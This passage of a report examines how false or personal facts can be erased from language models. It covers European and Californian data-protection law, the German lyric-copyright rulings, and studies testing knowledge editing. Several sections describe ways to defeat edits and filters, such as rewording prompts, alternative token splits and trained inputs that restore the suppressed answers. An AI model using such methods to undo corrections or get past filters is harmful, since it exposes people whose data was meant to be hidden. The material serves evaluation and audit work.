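A controller that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under Article 19, when it corrects or erases data, it must also tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. For a model, that could mean contacting the companies that hold earlier versions.

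Article 11 limits most of people's rights over their data when a controller doesn't need to identify them and can show that it is unable to. Those rights then fall away unless people provide information that makes them identifiable. France's data protection regulator, CNIL, explains how this applies to AI in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026). It does not think that a developer can currently find everything a large model has memorised about a person without that person's help. A developer may therefore ask people for the prompts that made the model reveal their data. CNIL also recommends that developers keep a list of carefully chosen prompts for checking what a model produces about someone. If the checks find nothing but cannot rule out memorisation, the developer should tell the person so.

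This is reasonable, but it puts much of the work on Varnholt. She has to know which question brings out the accusation, and she will probably send the one she happened to type. If the company tests and blocks only that question, the model may still make the accusation in response to others.

She may also be writing to the wrong company. CNIL points out that an answer may come from a web search or a connected document store rather than from the model, and that the user may not be able to tell. Erasing something from a document store is technically possible, but if a third party added the store, she has to send the request to that party.

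### When a model counts as containing personal data

These rights may cover a model's parameters as well as its training data, although a developer could argue that parameters are only numbers. The Irish regulator asked the EDPB about this in September 2024. That December, the EDPB concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that a model can absorb personal data into its parameters in mathematical form, and that people may still be able to extract it. A model whose purpose is to provide personal data from its training set, such as one trained further on recordings of someone's voice to imitate it, always contains personal data. For all other models, regulators have to decide case by case.

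A model counts as anonymous, and so falls outside the GDPR, only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data directly from its parameters or obtain it through queries, whether deliberately or by accident. This must be true for every person whose data was used in training. Regulators must consider all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account cost, time and the technology available. They should also consider what would happen if the model were accidentally leaked.

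A rare or difficult method of recovering personal data therefore doesn't automatically bring a model under the GDPR, but a method that people are reasonably likely to use does, even if ordinary questions don't reveal the data. The EDPB also says that regulators may reach different conclusions about a model that only a company's employees can use and one that is open to an unknown number of people with unknown methods. A developer would have difficulty claiming that R1 1776, which anyone can download, is anonymous.

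Output filters can help with only one half of the test. The EDPB notes that measures on a model's outputs may make it less likely that a question brings out personal data, but don't affect what someone with direct access to the model could extract, which it tells regulators to consider as well. It also warns that passing a test against well-known attacks is evidence of resistance to those attacks only. If the developer's documents don't let a regulator confirm that the measures worked, the regulator can treat that as a breach in itself. The burden of proving whether the data are gone is therefore on the developer, not Varnholt.

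"Insignificant" sets no numerical threshold, so a regulator who learned that a removed fact came back in two attempts out of a hundred would still have to decide whether that was too many. For somebody's home address, it probably would be.

The test also fits Varnholt's case awkwardly, because it concerns people whose data were in the training set. The EDPB recognises that personal data inferred from a model may be inaccurate, so the accusation is not outside the law just because it is false. But if the training data contained no document about her and the model simply attached a crime to a name, it is less clear that the model contains her data at all, even though its answer is about her. In a draft of its guidance *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), the French regulator CNIL took the view that an output can be personal data regardless of its accuracy.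 CNIL added, however, that when a model infers an output from personal data in the prompt rather than from its own memory, the user is responsible for it, not the provider. If a user typed Varnholt's name and the model invented the conviction, the developer might argue that her complaint should go to the user.

In 2024, California's legislature passed Assembly Bill 1008, which amended the state's consumer privacy law to make clear that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. The law's right to deletion is narrower than Europe's. It covers information that a business collected from the consumer, so it would do little for someone whose name reached a developer through other people's web pages.

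The EU's definition of personal data may also change. In its Digital Omnibus package of November 2025, the European Commission proposed that information should not count as personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. A developer might then argue that its model's parameters hold no personal data for it, because it can't identify anyone from them. The Council, which represents the member states, reportedly dropped the change from its compromise text, according to *EDPB Guidelines On Anonymisation*, an article on the legal news site Mondaq. As of July 2026, it was uncertain whether the change would survive negotiations between the EU institutions.

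In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data stripped of direct identifiers need not be personal data for everyone who receives them. The EDPB took this up in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, published for consultation in July 2026. Mondaq's *The EDPB’s Anonymisation Standard* explains that the same data may be anonymous for one organisation and not for another, but the risk of identification must still be insignificant. The law firm Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping, and Blockchain* lists the draft's three criteria for anonymous data: nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to another record about the same person, or draw a specific and meaningful inference from it.

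None of this would make much difference to Varnholt, because she is identifiable when the user types her name, and the developer can type it too. The change would matter more for people whom a model describes without naming, or whose details come out only when someone combines the answer with information the developer lacks.

### Retrain where proportionate, otherwise filter

CNIL considers that large language models trained on public sources generally contain personal data, so people have rights over the model as well as the training data. It recommends that a company tell people which of the two it has acted on. This is especially important when someone's data have been removed from the training set but the existing model hasn't changed, as happened to the person whose complaint the Irish regulator recorded as resolved.

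CNIL regards retraining as the most effective response, since it erases or corrects data in the model itself. The company changes the training data and then retrains the model. It can handle many requests in one periodic retraining, much as Liu suggested. But the GDPR gives a company one month to respond, and at most two more if the request is complex or there are many requests. A company that won't retrain in that time can use a filter until it does. After retraining, the company has to provide the new version to its users, if necessary with a contract that requires them to use only an up-to-date version.

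If retraining would be disproportionate, temporarily or permanently, CNIL recommends other measures, mainly filters on the output. It added this option after its 2024 draft, which offered retraining as the only remedy for the model itself. CNIL accepts filters only if the company demonstrates that they are effective and robust enough, by which it means that they "cannot be circumvented".

Few filters would meet that standard if regulators took it literally. ChatGPT's name filter did not operate in OpenAI's API, and Robby Starbuck got past Meta's block by asking about corporate diversity policies. Presumably CNIL will accept a filter that withstands serious attempts to bypass it, but it doesn't specify how many attempts or what kind. CNIL also expects a model's provider to ensure that filters are in place in the products built on the model, and to give other companies the means to apply them.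 OpenAI's filter for Brian Hood's name would not have met that expectation either.

CNIL prefers general rules to a list of the people who have complained. A general rule might detect names and other personal details in an answer and replace them before the user sees it. This protects people who have never heard of their rights, and the company doesn't have to keep a list of names. A list may also reveal who has objected, because outsiders can notice that the chatbot behaves differently when certain names come up, as Reddit users did with David Mayer. CNIL therefore asks companies that use a list to keep it secure and to assess how far it helps outsiders identify people.

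CNIL recommends general rules for products whose purpose isn't to produce personal data. A chatbot that summarises contracts can probably replace every name without much loss. A general-purpose chatbot can't, because people use it to ask who runs France or who wrote a novel. Its developer would have to let the model name public figures but not private individuals, and someone would have to decide whether Varnholt counts as a public figure once a newspaper has printed her name. In practice, the developer may end up using the list, which CNIL considers second best.

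Whether a company has to act depends on whether the remedy is proportionate. CNIL weighs how sensitive the data are, and what harm their disclosure could do, against the remedy's environmental impact and the computation, staff and money it would take. In one of its examples, a public figure asks a developer to erase them from a large language model that correctly informs users about the public roles of such people. Retraining would be very expensive, and the developer may in principle refuse. In another example, an insurer's model reveals what one customer was paid to settle a claim. There the controller must in principle propose a solution, even though the customer had not objected to being in the training data.

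Varnholt's case is much closer to the insurance customer's. CNIL specifically says that people have good reason to object when a model wrongly accuses them of criminal conduct or presents them as dead. Varnholt probably could not force a developer to retrain a frontier model for her alone, but the developer would have trouble justifying doing nothing. CNIL seems to have in mind a robust filter now and a correction in the next training run.

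Knowledge editing and unlearning have an uncertain place in this scheme. CNIL calls research on unlearning promising but names only retraining and filters as the main techniques available today, though it allows other methods that prove effective. It also warns companies that if the techniques improve, they may have to grant some requests that they can refuse today. In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB lists unlearning, which a developer might use when people show that a model has memorised their data, and techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data" among the extra safeguards that can help a company justify its use of data. It says that companies should not confuse such safeguards with what the law already requires. So a developer that runs NPO on Varnholt's data can cite this in its favour, but it can't assume that it has complied with Article 17.

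CNIL's position is that a company that cannot identify people in its training data does not have to keep the data just to answer requests, even if it would need the data to retrain the model. A developer may therefore have lawfully deleted the training data by the time a request arrives. Any personal data still in use would then be in the model, where it is hardest to remove.

### How organisations handle erasure in practice

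The EDPB's survey is the broadest evidence of how organisations handle erasure requests, though it covers erasure in general. In 2025, 32 data protection authorities contacted 7,943 controllers using a common questionnaire, and 764 replied. Nine of the authorities were running formal investigations, and the rest were mostly gathering facts. The respondents included 431 public bodies, about half of them local authorities, and 325 private organisations.

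The low response rate is mainly due to four authorities that wrote to very large numbers of organisations and heard back from between 0.6% and 14% of them. The EDPB suggests that some organisations may not have replied because they had no procedure for erasure requests or feared an investigation. If so, the survey makes practice look better than it is. Most respondents had received no erasure requests in the previous two years. But people do use the right, which accounted for 17% of complaints to the Irish regulator in 2025, according to Mondaq's *A Record-Breaking Year*.

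Almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as average. They found that respondents commonly anonymise data instead of deleting them, for instance to keep the statistics. This is acceptable if nobody can identify the person afterwards. But several authorities found organisations that had only masked part of the data or replaced names with codes, which does not meet the GDPR's requirements for deletion. Large organisations were not reliably better at this than medium-sized ones. Some other respondents let people delete their account or app but kept the data in their internal systems, and seemed to think this complied with an erasure request.

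The main report does not discuss AI models, so it does not cover how often developers retrain, edit or filter them. Its findings are still relevant to developers, because organisations were treating hidden records as erased even in ordinary databases, which are a much easier case than language models. The regulators clearly do not regard hiding a record as erasing it. An output filter has much in common with a deleted account whose data remain on the company's servers.

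Half of the authorities that responded to the survey were also concerned about how organisations erase data from back-ups. The EDPB accepts that altering a back-up is not always advisable, since its purpose is to restore a system after an attack. In that case, it expects the organisation to keep a record of erasure requests and apply them again to the restored system, as far as possible. A developer that goes back to an older version of a model would need a similar record, or it would unknowingly lose the corrections made since that version.

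Ireland's Data Protection Commission sees more of the large AI companies than any other European authority, because many of them have their European headquarters in Ireland. Its report *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), published in September 2026, covers its supervision of AI products between 2021 and 2025. The contents page lists a chapter on the right to object but none on correction or erasure. According to Legal 500's *The Data Protection Commission’s 2026 AI Insight Report* (2026), the regulator dealt with about 180 AI products and services and made recommendations on 59% of the AI launches in 2024 and 2025. Its involvement caused no delay to 95% of launches.

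Meta announced in May 2024 that it would train its language model on users' personal data. When the Irish data protection regulator examined the case, it found that Meta's notices confused people and that they had difficulty with the form for objecting. A&O Shearman's *Irish Supervisory Authority DPC Publishes AI Insights Report* (2026), a law firm's summary, also highlights the need for robust ways to object to training. The firm adds that the regulator's recommendations are not binding and that the regulator does not certify products as compliant.

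This emphasis probably reflects when the regulator gets involved, which is usually before launch. Acting then is also easiest, because data kept out of the training set don't have to be removed later. The EDPB's 2024 opinion similarly suggests that developers wait for a reasonable period between collecting data and using them, so that people have time to exercise their rights. But a right to object before training is of little use to people who discover a problem only in the finished product, as Holmen did when he asked ChatGPT who he was and got the murder story.

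### Whether a hidden fact is an erased one

noyb's demand for full retraining has a solid basis in the ordinary meaning of the word. People don't usually say that they have erased a letter when they have locked it in a drawer. The EDPB cites a 2017 judgment in which the Court of Justice took the erasure of examination scripts to mean their destruction. It also rejects partial masking as a form of deletion. And the test for anonymous models covers direct extraction, so a company that adds a filter has generally not taken its model outside the GDPR. If Varnholt had a right to erasure before the filter, the data to which it applied are still in the model afterwards.

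CNIL doesn't really dispute this. It describes filters as dealing with a model's effects without deleting data from the model. But it argues that the right to erasure isn't absolute. For models, CNIL reasons, erasure mostly follows from the right to object, and a company can override an objection if it has compelling legitimate grounds. The freedom to conduct a business and the cost of retraining both weigh in the company's favor. Companies may therefore use a filter instead when the law doesn't oblige them to erase.

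This works for someone who objects to lawful processing, such as the public figure in CNIL's example. It works less well when the company had no right to use the data, because unlawful processing is a separate ground for erasure that doesn't depend on an objection. Cost is not among the five reasons for refusing either. A person who wants a false statement corrected can also rely on Article 16, which lists no exceptions. CNIL applies its proportionality test to correction too, and a court might one day question its legal basis in the GDPR for doing so.

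Under the EDPB's opinion, a regulator can order a developer that processed data unlawfully to erase part of the dataset or, where that isn't possible, the whole dataset or even the model. But the EDPB also tells regulators to keep such orders proportionate and to consider their technical and financial feasibility, the risks to people and the amount of data involved. Before ordering a company to delete a model, a regulator may consider whether retraining would fix the problem. So cost can limit what a regulator orders, even when it doesn't limit the person's rights.

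The two positions are therefore closer than they first appear. A fact that people can recover by reasonably likely means has not been erased, and CNIL's own standard would also reject a filter that let them recover it. The positions differ on whether a company must pay for retraining when a filter would keep the fact hidden. The filters on public record haven't done this very well. If a company relies on one, its legal position depends on evidence that the old fact stays hidden when users reword their questions, and it will need to keep collecting that evidence because users and their methods change.

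Full retraining would not end every dispute, since a retrained model could still generate a false claim that Varnholt had been convicted of a crime. She could then complain that its answers about her were inaccurate, even though the company had fully erased her data.

### Song lyrics in the parameters

Copyright owners have had more success than privacy complainants in getting a court to rule on what a model contains. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. OpenAI accepted that it had used the lyrics to train GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It argued that the models store only statistical patterns, not specific texts, and that users are responsible for what their prompts produce.

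On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court largely sided with GEMA against OpenAI. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, the court found that simple requests, such as asking for the words of a named song, could produce large parts of the lyrics almost unchanged. It treated the lyrics' presence in the model's parameters as a copy, even though they are stored as probabilities. GEMA did not have to show where in the model the lyrics were, only that the model could generate recognisable versions of them. Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* reports that the court also rejected OpenAI's reliance on an EU copyright exception for analysing large amounts of text, and held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the outputs.

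The ruling is not final, and OpenAI's appeal is before the Munich Higher Regional Court. OpenAI argues that the ruling rests on a misunderstanding of how AI models work, according to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026).

In 2026 the Regional Court again ruled for GEMA, this time against the American AI music company Suno, as reported in Music Week's *GEMA wins court ruling on breach of copyright by AI music firm*. Suno disagrees with the ruling and was considering an appeal. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), an article in a journalists' union newsletter, explains that the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which loses some detail but still contains the picture or the song. The newsletter adds that this contradicts a British court's ruling in the picture agency Getty's case against the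 AI company Stability AI, so European courts do not yet agree on whether a model contains the material people can get out of it.

If the Munich view prevails, it will be harder for a company to answer a copyright claim with a filter than to answer a privacy request with one. A filter could stop ChatGPT from printing the lyrics, but the copy in the parameters would remain, and the court treated that copy itself as an infringement. A song's owner also doesn't face CNIL's test, which weighs sensitivity against the cost of retraining. However, the judgment against OpenAI relied on simple requests that any user might type. A company that had used unlearning to make those requests fail could argue that its model no longer holds a copy, and GEMA would presumably respond with any longer or more unusual prompts that still produced the lyrics.

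## Experiments on corrected facts

A company that edited its model to stop calling Ilse Varnholt a convicted fraudster would need to know whether people using the chatbot get the new answer and whether they can still bring back the old one. Researchers have tested both on open models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the models behind the leading chatbots. In the stricter tests, edits that had looked nearly perfect gave the right answer less than half the time on average. The old answer also returned often, sometimes after only a mention of it earlier in the conversation.

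### Starting from real mistakes

For years, the standard tests of knowledge editing did not check whether the model was wrong before the edit. In *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, on three popular test sets before editing it, and it already scored between 37% and 61%. After ROME edits, it scored about 96% or 97% on all three, but those scores don't show how many mistakes the edits corrected.

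HalluEditBench contains only facts that the model being tested gets wrong. To build it, researchers took 143,557 facts from Wikidata, a public database, discarded those with more than one right answer, and turned the rest into questions. For each of three models with seven or eight billion parameters, they sampled about 2,000 of the questions the model got wrong and tried seven ways of correcting the mistakes. FT-M, a form of fine-tuning that had scored nearly 100% on older tests, corrected only around 60% of the mistakes in two of the three models. MEMIT's score dropped similarly.

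GRACE, a method that leaves the model's parameters unchanged and stores corrections in an added module, did best on the exact questions whose answers the researchers had corrected. But on other questions about the same facts, such as rephrased, yes-or-no and multiple-choice versions, it did worse than the unedited model. Before editing, the models had answered some of these other versions correctly while getting the original question wrong. A chatbot might therefore call Varnholt a fraudster when a user asks who she is, but correctly answer "no" when asked whether a court has convicted her. A company that edits the first answer and checks only that one could make the second wrong without noticing.

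Including the correct fact in the text accompanying the question held up better across the different versions than any change to the parameters. But when Huang and colleagues told the models for up to ten turns that their corrected answers were wrong, the models that had the fact only in the accompanying text gave way more than the others. Some users argue with chatbots, particularly when they already believe the old claim.

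### Letting the model finish its own answer

The way researchers scored the answers was a larger problem. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 19,249 questions from three widely used question-answering sets and edited models on the questions they had answered wrongly. They made each edit on a fresh copy of the model so that earlier edits could not interfere. Across six editing methods, the edited Llama 2 7B models answered correctly 38.5% of the time on average. According to Yang and colleagues, earlier evaluations had reported 96.8%.

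Most of the earlier tests used teacher forcing. Normally each token (a word or a piece of one) in a model's answer depends on the tokens before it, including any wrong ones. With teacher forcing, the test feeds the model the correct earlier tokens, whatever the model would have generated itself. For example, one question in the collection asks whom Grete Stern married, and the right answer is Horacio Coppola. Even if the model would have started with another name, it receives "Horacio" and only has to continue with "Coppola". The test also stops when the output is as long as the right answer, so it ignores anything the model would have added.

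Teacher forcing is a sensible way to train a model because it keeps one early mistake from ruining the rest of the example. In a test, though, it gives the model the earlier part of the correct answer, which a user asking a chatbot about Varnholt would not do.

Yang and colleagues also made the test more realistic one step at a time, using Llama 3 8B and 3,000 of their questions. Each row below keeps the changes in the rows above it. The first three rows show how many of the answer's tokens matched, and the last two show the share of answers that another language model judged correct.

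| Test condition | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, question alone | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Instructions placed before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
| Model continues from its own output | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% | 3.6% |
| Another model judges the answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% | 0.3% |
| Answer runs on until the model ends it | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% | 0% |

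For four of the five methods, the biggest drop came from letting the model keep writing after its answer. Some edited models gave the right answer and then kept repeating it, while others added something irrelevant or false. When the right answer was "April 1st", one model continued with "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". (WISE, like GRACE, stores its corrections outside the original parameters, and the ROME column uses a repaired version of the method.)

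It is debatable whether all of these should count as failures. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, reuse this study's grading instructions, which tell the judge to mark a repeated answer as incorrect. They also object that the right answers usually have fewer than five tokens, while the judge may have to read up to 512, which could bias its verdict. A chatbot that repeats "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" four times is broken, but it has named the right physicist. The low scores therefore reflect both failed corrections and damage to the model's ability to stop. The difference would matter a lot to Varnholt, because an answer that begins with "no criminal convictions" and then describes her trial is no use to her.

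The 38.5% is also an average over methods of very different quality, from GRACE at 1.2% and WISE at 21.6% to ROME at 58.5% and FT-M at 61.1%. A company would choose one of the better methods and might then expect somewhat more than half of its corrections to work. The gap isn't due to the harder questions either, because scores also fell on older question sets when the researchers switched to the realistic test. The average over methods and models dropped from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact, the ROME team's own collection of false facts, and from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE.

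### A thousand corrections, then half a million

A company has to apply successive corrections to the same model, so Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in a row to each of three models. By the end, models edited with ROME or MEMIT correctly answered at most 0.2% of the questions whose answers had been corrected. The average across all the editing methods was about 9%.

FT-M kept the most corrections, between 23% and 53% depending on the model, but the three models then scored only 0.4%, 7.2% and 20.4% on unrelated questions. GRACE left unrelated answers untouched but kept only about 2% of its corrections. Neither result would be acceptable in a product, and a developer who tested only the corrected questions would miss the damage FT-M did to unrelated answers.

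MEMIT did better when it inserted all 1,000 facts in one batch, as its developers intended, but it still scored below 30% on Llama 3 8B, the model the researchers used for this comparison. In a smaller trial, they edited the same model with five batches of 20 facts and retested the earlier batches after each new one. The first batch scored well initially, but its score fell sharply as the researchers added later ones. A developer using MEMIT would probably have to keep every correction on file and reinsert them all into the original model for each update.

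In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) compared successive copies of Wikidata from February to July 2024 and turned the differences into 506,035 questions and answers. These were real changes, though some were only new entries for old facts. The study's five models, each with about seven or eight billion parameters, initially got around 82% of the questions wrong. When the researchers applied the changes one by one, ROME and MEMIT collapsed within the first few hundred. WISE did not, but within 10,000 changes its accuracy had fallen back to about its level before editing.

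The researchers compared these methods with retrieval. The retrieval system stored every new question and answer, then gave the model the two entries most similar to each incoming question. Retrieval was nearly three times as accurate as editing on the changed facts. It scored 78.6% on rephrased questions and 66.2% on questions rewritten in the voice of a character such as a pirate or a detective. Looking up the entries at most doubled the response time.

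Retrieval worked poorly for questions that combined two facts. For example, one pair in the collection is that podcasts are named after the iPod and that Apple makes the iPod. A question about which company makes the device that podcasts are named after doesn't mention the iPod, so the lookup often misses the second fact. The system found both facts for only 10% of such questions. Even when it found both, the models struggled to combine them. Scores on older changes also declined as the store grew, because more of the retrieved entries were irrelevant.

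The comparison favors retrieval because the store held the test's own questions and answers. A real shop's refund policy is written in paragraphs, with exceptions, and customers ask about it in words the shop didn't anticipate. Still, retrieval beat editing by so much that it would probably do better even with a more realistic store.

Ordinary fine-tuning also beat the specialised editing methods. Thede and colleagues trained a small add-on to the model on each batch of changes, then blended only part of the result into the previous weights. This took no extra time per answer and kept working across all half a million changes, although it never came close to retrieval. A company that can't accept slower answers might do better with this than with ROME or MEMIT.

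### When the conversation mentions the old answer

The results so far concern questions asked more or less on their own, but in a chat, other messages come first. In *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025), researchers at Seoul National University tested how much this matters by placing sentences before each question about an edited fact. The sentences used words linked in Wikidata to the subject, the old answer or the new one. Methods that did well on the question alone often failed when these sentences were added.

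The models' attention mechanism, which weighs the earlier words when computing the next one, gave too much weight to words connected with the old answer. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* also found that the same sentences did more harm when they came from the user than when they appeared as the model's own earlier words. This is a problem for chatbots, because most of their context comes from the user.

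The researchers then built a method that makes an edit while varying the text in front of it and penalises differences in the model's internal activity. Others have also made progress on the same test. *SUIT* (2025) reports average scores of 74.5% for MEMIT, 91.0% for AlphaEdit, a later method that tries to confine each change to directions that existing facts don't use, and 93.7% for the paper's own method. MEMIT's lowest score, 70.4%, came when the extra sentences used words one step removed from the old answer. Newer methods have therefore fixed much of the problem in this mild form, where the context only touches on related matters.

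Edits do much worse when the context is about the old answer. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to the plain question but returns to the old one after certain text. They tested seven methods on three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, using text that repeated the old answer, described it or asked about it. On Llama 3 8B with edits from CounterFact, AlphaEdit gave the new answer to the plain question every time. With a short description of the old answer in front, the model returned to the old answer in 72.5% of cases, compared with 55.0% for ROME and 52.8% for MEMIT. With a question containing the old answer in front instead, the old answer came back in roughly 29% to 40% of cases, depending on the method.

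These percentages probably overstate how vulnerable an ordinary edit is. Xie and colleagues built their test sets by evaluating many edits and keeping the cases that met their definition, so they selected for vulnerability. The text they give the model also contains the old answer, so the model could copy it instead of recalling it. They argue against copying by tracing the old answer to particular attention components in the later layers and showing that these components influence the outcome. That is reasonable evidence that the model retains something of the old fact, but the test can't show how much of each returned answer came from what the model retained.

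It may not matter to the person concerned where the answer came from. Someone who types "Wasn't Ilse Varnholt convicted of fraud?" is asking an ordinary question, not attacking the chatbot. People who have heard the accusation are also the most likely to put it in their question, so Varnholt's correction might hold for strangers who ask who she is but fail for neighbours who have heard the rumour.

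The ROME formula may explain why context matters so much. Text before Varnholt's name changes the model's internal activity at that name, and therefore the key on which the correction depends. ROME averages the key over random snippets to allow for this, but a snippet about fraud trials may change the key more than random text does. Consistent with this, Xie and colleagues found that when they put their text in front, the new answer built up more weakly in the earlier layers at the end of the subject's name.

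### Making the model choose

Gu and colleagues tested edits with multiple-choice questions. They edited 1,000 facts into Llama 3 8B and then asked the model to choose between its original answer and the new one, in some versions with "uncertain" as a third option. They reasoned that a model might reproduce a few trained words without having replaced the old fact, and that putting both answers side by side would expose this.

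They compared AlphaEdit with two other recent methods, RLEdit and UltraEdit. Under teacher forcing, all three scored between 90% and 96%. Without it, the models edited with AlphaEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit produced the new answer word for word 78.0%, 72.5% and 58.5% of the time. When they had to choose, the models edited with RLEdit and UltraEdit picked the new answer 41.9% and 37.3% of the time. The unedited model had already picked it in 33.7% of cases, so these two methods barely changed the choice. AlphaEdit raised the rate to 79.4%, but in longer runs of up to 20,000 edits it steadily lowered the model's scores on general tests.

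The paper calls the mismatch "surface compliance" and treats the multiple-choice result as closer to what the model really holds. That seems too strong, because picking a letter is also just an output, and the question again displays the old answer. Neither result has to show what the model really holds. A safer conclusion is that a correction that works when a user asks an open question may fail when the user offers two possible answers.

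Short passages had a stronger effect than any of the edits. Adding a passage that supported the old answer cut AlphaEdit's share of correct choices from 79.4% to 5.9%. A passage supporting the new answer raised the unedited model's share from 33.7% to 88.5%, higher than any edit achieved on its own. A company that can supply a reliable document with the question may therefore not need to edit the model. If it does edit the model, unreliable documents from a web search can still mislead it.

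Gu and colleagues also changed the same facts three times, first inserting the right answers, then replacing them with false ones, then restoring the right ones. After the third round, the model edited with AlphaEdit chose the right answer 56.8% of the time, down from 79.4% after the first. RLEdit and UltraEdit also ended below their first-round scores. Officeholders change and some court verdicts are overturned on appeal, so a company may well need to correct the same entry twice. These results come from models of no more than eight billion parameters and mainly from one set of facts, a limit the researchers attribute to computing resources.

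### Splitting the same words differently

A model reads text as tokens rather than letters. Software called a tokenizer cuts the text into these tokens, and it always cuts the same text the same way. The model's vocabulary allows other cuts, and someone running the model on their own computer can choose one, which changes the model's internal activity even though the words are the same.

Editing methods find and change a fact using the standard cut of the text into tokens. In *The Tokens Remember*, Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) checked whether the change also holds under other cuts. They tested five editing methods and one unlearning method on five open models with 8 or 13 billion parameters. For each fact, they tried 30 randomly chosen alternative cuts. On average, 38.6% of the attempts brought back the old answer.

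The 38.6% figure is a share of attempts, not of facts. One fact may return in most of its 30 attempts and another in none, so the share of facts that someone could bring back at least once is at least 38.6% and probably a good deal higher. Even an unedited model gives the original answer less reliably when the cuts are unusual. In one test, with MEMIT on Llama 3 8B and facts about real authors, 70.1% of the alternative cuts produced the original answer before the edit and 43.8% did afterwards, a drop of a little over a third. Another 26.5% of the attempts after the edit produced neither the old answer nor the new one.

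Someone trying to find out what a developer had changed would not normally know the old answer, so Baser and colleagues also tried to recover it from the edited model alone. Apart from the new answer, the model's most frequent answer was the original in 60.9% of cases, and the original was among the top five in 74.5%. Their method could also often tell whether a fact had been changed at all. Its F1 score, which combines missed changes and false alarms, was 84.2%.

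An edit can therefore reveal who has objected, the same problem that CNIL noticed with lists of blocked names. Someone who suspects that Varnholt asked for a correction could check the downloaded model for signs of one. They would have to know to ask about her, because the method starts from a question about a particular fact.

This recovery needs direct access to the model, because a hosted chatbot splits the user's text into tokens itself and a visitor to its website can't control how. The result matters mostly to companies that release their models' parameters, as Perplexity did with R1 1776, and to anyone who relies on those copies to keep a fact hidden.

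A developer could try to cover the alternative cuts in advance. When the researchers repeated the MEMIT change to include the cuts that had bypassed it, the share of attempts that recovered the old answer fell from 32% to 4% after four rounds. But the side effects on neighbouring facts grew to 8.6 times their original size. In Varnholt's case, the neighbours might be other bookkeepers or other people called Ilse, and a company would have to decide how many answers about them it was willing to disturb to protect the answer about her.

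### Training an input to bring the old answer back

Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) reported the highest recovery rate in November 2026, in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*. They trained an input that, when placed before a question, steers an edited model back towards its original answer. Unlike earlier researchers who undid edits by changing the parameters again, they left the edited parameters alone. With the trained input, the edited models returned to the old answer for 80.07% of the facts tested.

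The input consists of 16 lists of numbers in the form the model uses internally for tokens. They don't correspond to real words, so nobody could type them into a chat window. A second version, which uses 16 real tokens that a user could paste in as text, recovered 49.0%. In both versions the same input goes before every question, and it contains nothing about the particular fact.

The researchers edited GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B with five methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit. They first confirmed that the edits worked on plain questions, with scores between 85% and 97%. They then trained the input on 1,000 edited facts and tested it on 1,000 others, so it can't have stored the answers to the test facts. Some questions have few plausible answers, such as which position a footballer plays in, so good guessing may account for part of the score on the test facts, but it seems unlikely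 to account for most of it. The edited models evidently still held much of what the edits had seemed to replace.

"Recovery" here means that the edited model's top prediction matched the unedited model's, whether or not that answer was true. Many of the recovered answers may have been wrong, since in a separate test a judging model marked only 21.7% of the unedited GPT-2 XL's answers as correct, 33.0% of GPT-J's and 52.8% of Llama 3's. Matching the unedited model is still the relevant measure for a correction, because the question about Varnholt is whether the model goes back to the false claim it made before.

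The trained inputs also helped models that nobody had edited, raising the average share of correct answers from 35.8% to 55.1%. Part of the input's effect may therefore be to help models recall facts in general, not to undo edits in particular. Baser and colleagues found that in MEMIT-edited models, the trained input reduced the edit's contribution by between 64% and 87%, because it changed the keys through which the edit acts. That fits the explanation for why context weakens an edit. But the reduction was about as large for facts that didn't come back as for those that did, so the reduction alone can't explain why some facts came back.

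To train the input, the researchers needed the edited model's parameters and the original answers to the training facts. For the stronger version, they also used the unedited model's predictions. Someone with only a chat window has none of this, but the developer does, and so does anyone who has downloaded both the original and edited versions of an open model. Once trained, the text version can be typed into a chat, so one person with access could in principle produce it for others to use. The study didn't test this on a hosted chatbot, where the developer's instructions and filters would also affect the result. It did find that the 16-list version still worked, only slightly less well, on a copy of the same model edited by a different method.

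Before telling Varnholt that the correction is in place, a developer could train such an input on its own edited model to find out how much of the old answer can still be recovered. The EDPB warns that resistance to well-known attacks is evidence only about those attacks, and this audit would extend the evidence to one more.

It is hard to tell how these results apply to the models that companies sell in 2026. GPT-2 XL dates from 2019 and GPT-J from 2021, and even Llama 3 8B is more than two years old. The 16-list version worked best on the newest of the three, Llama 3 (about 83%), while the text version worked best on the oldest, GPT-2 XL (about 52%). Three models are too few to establish a trend in either direction.

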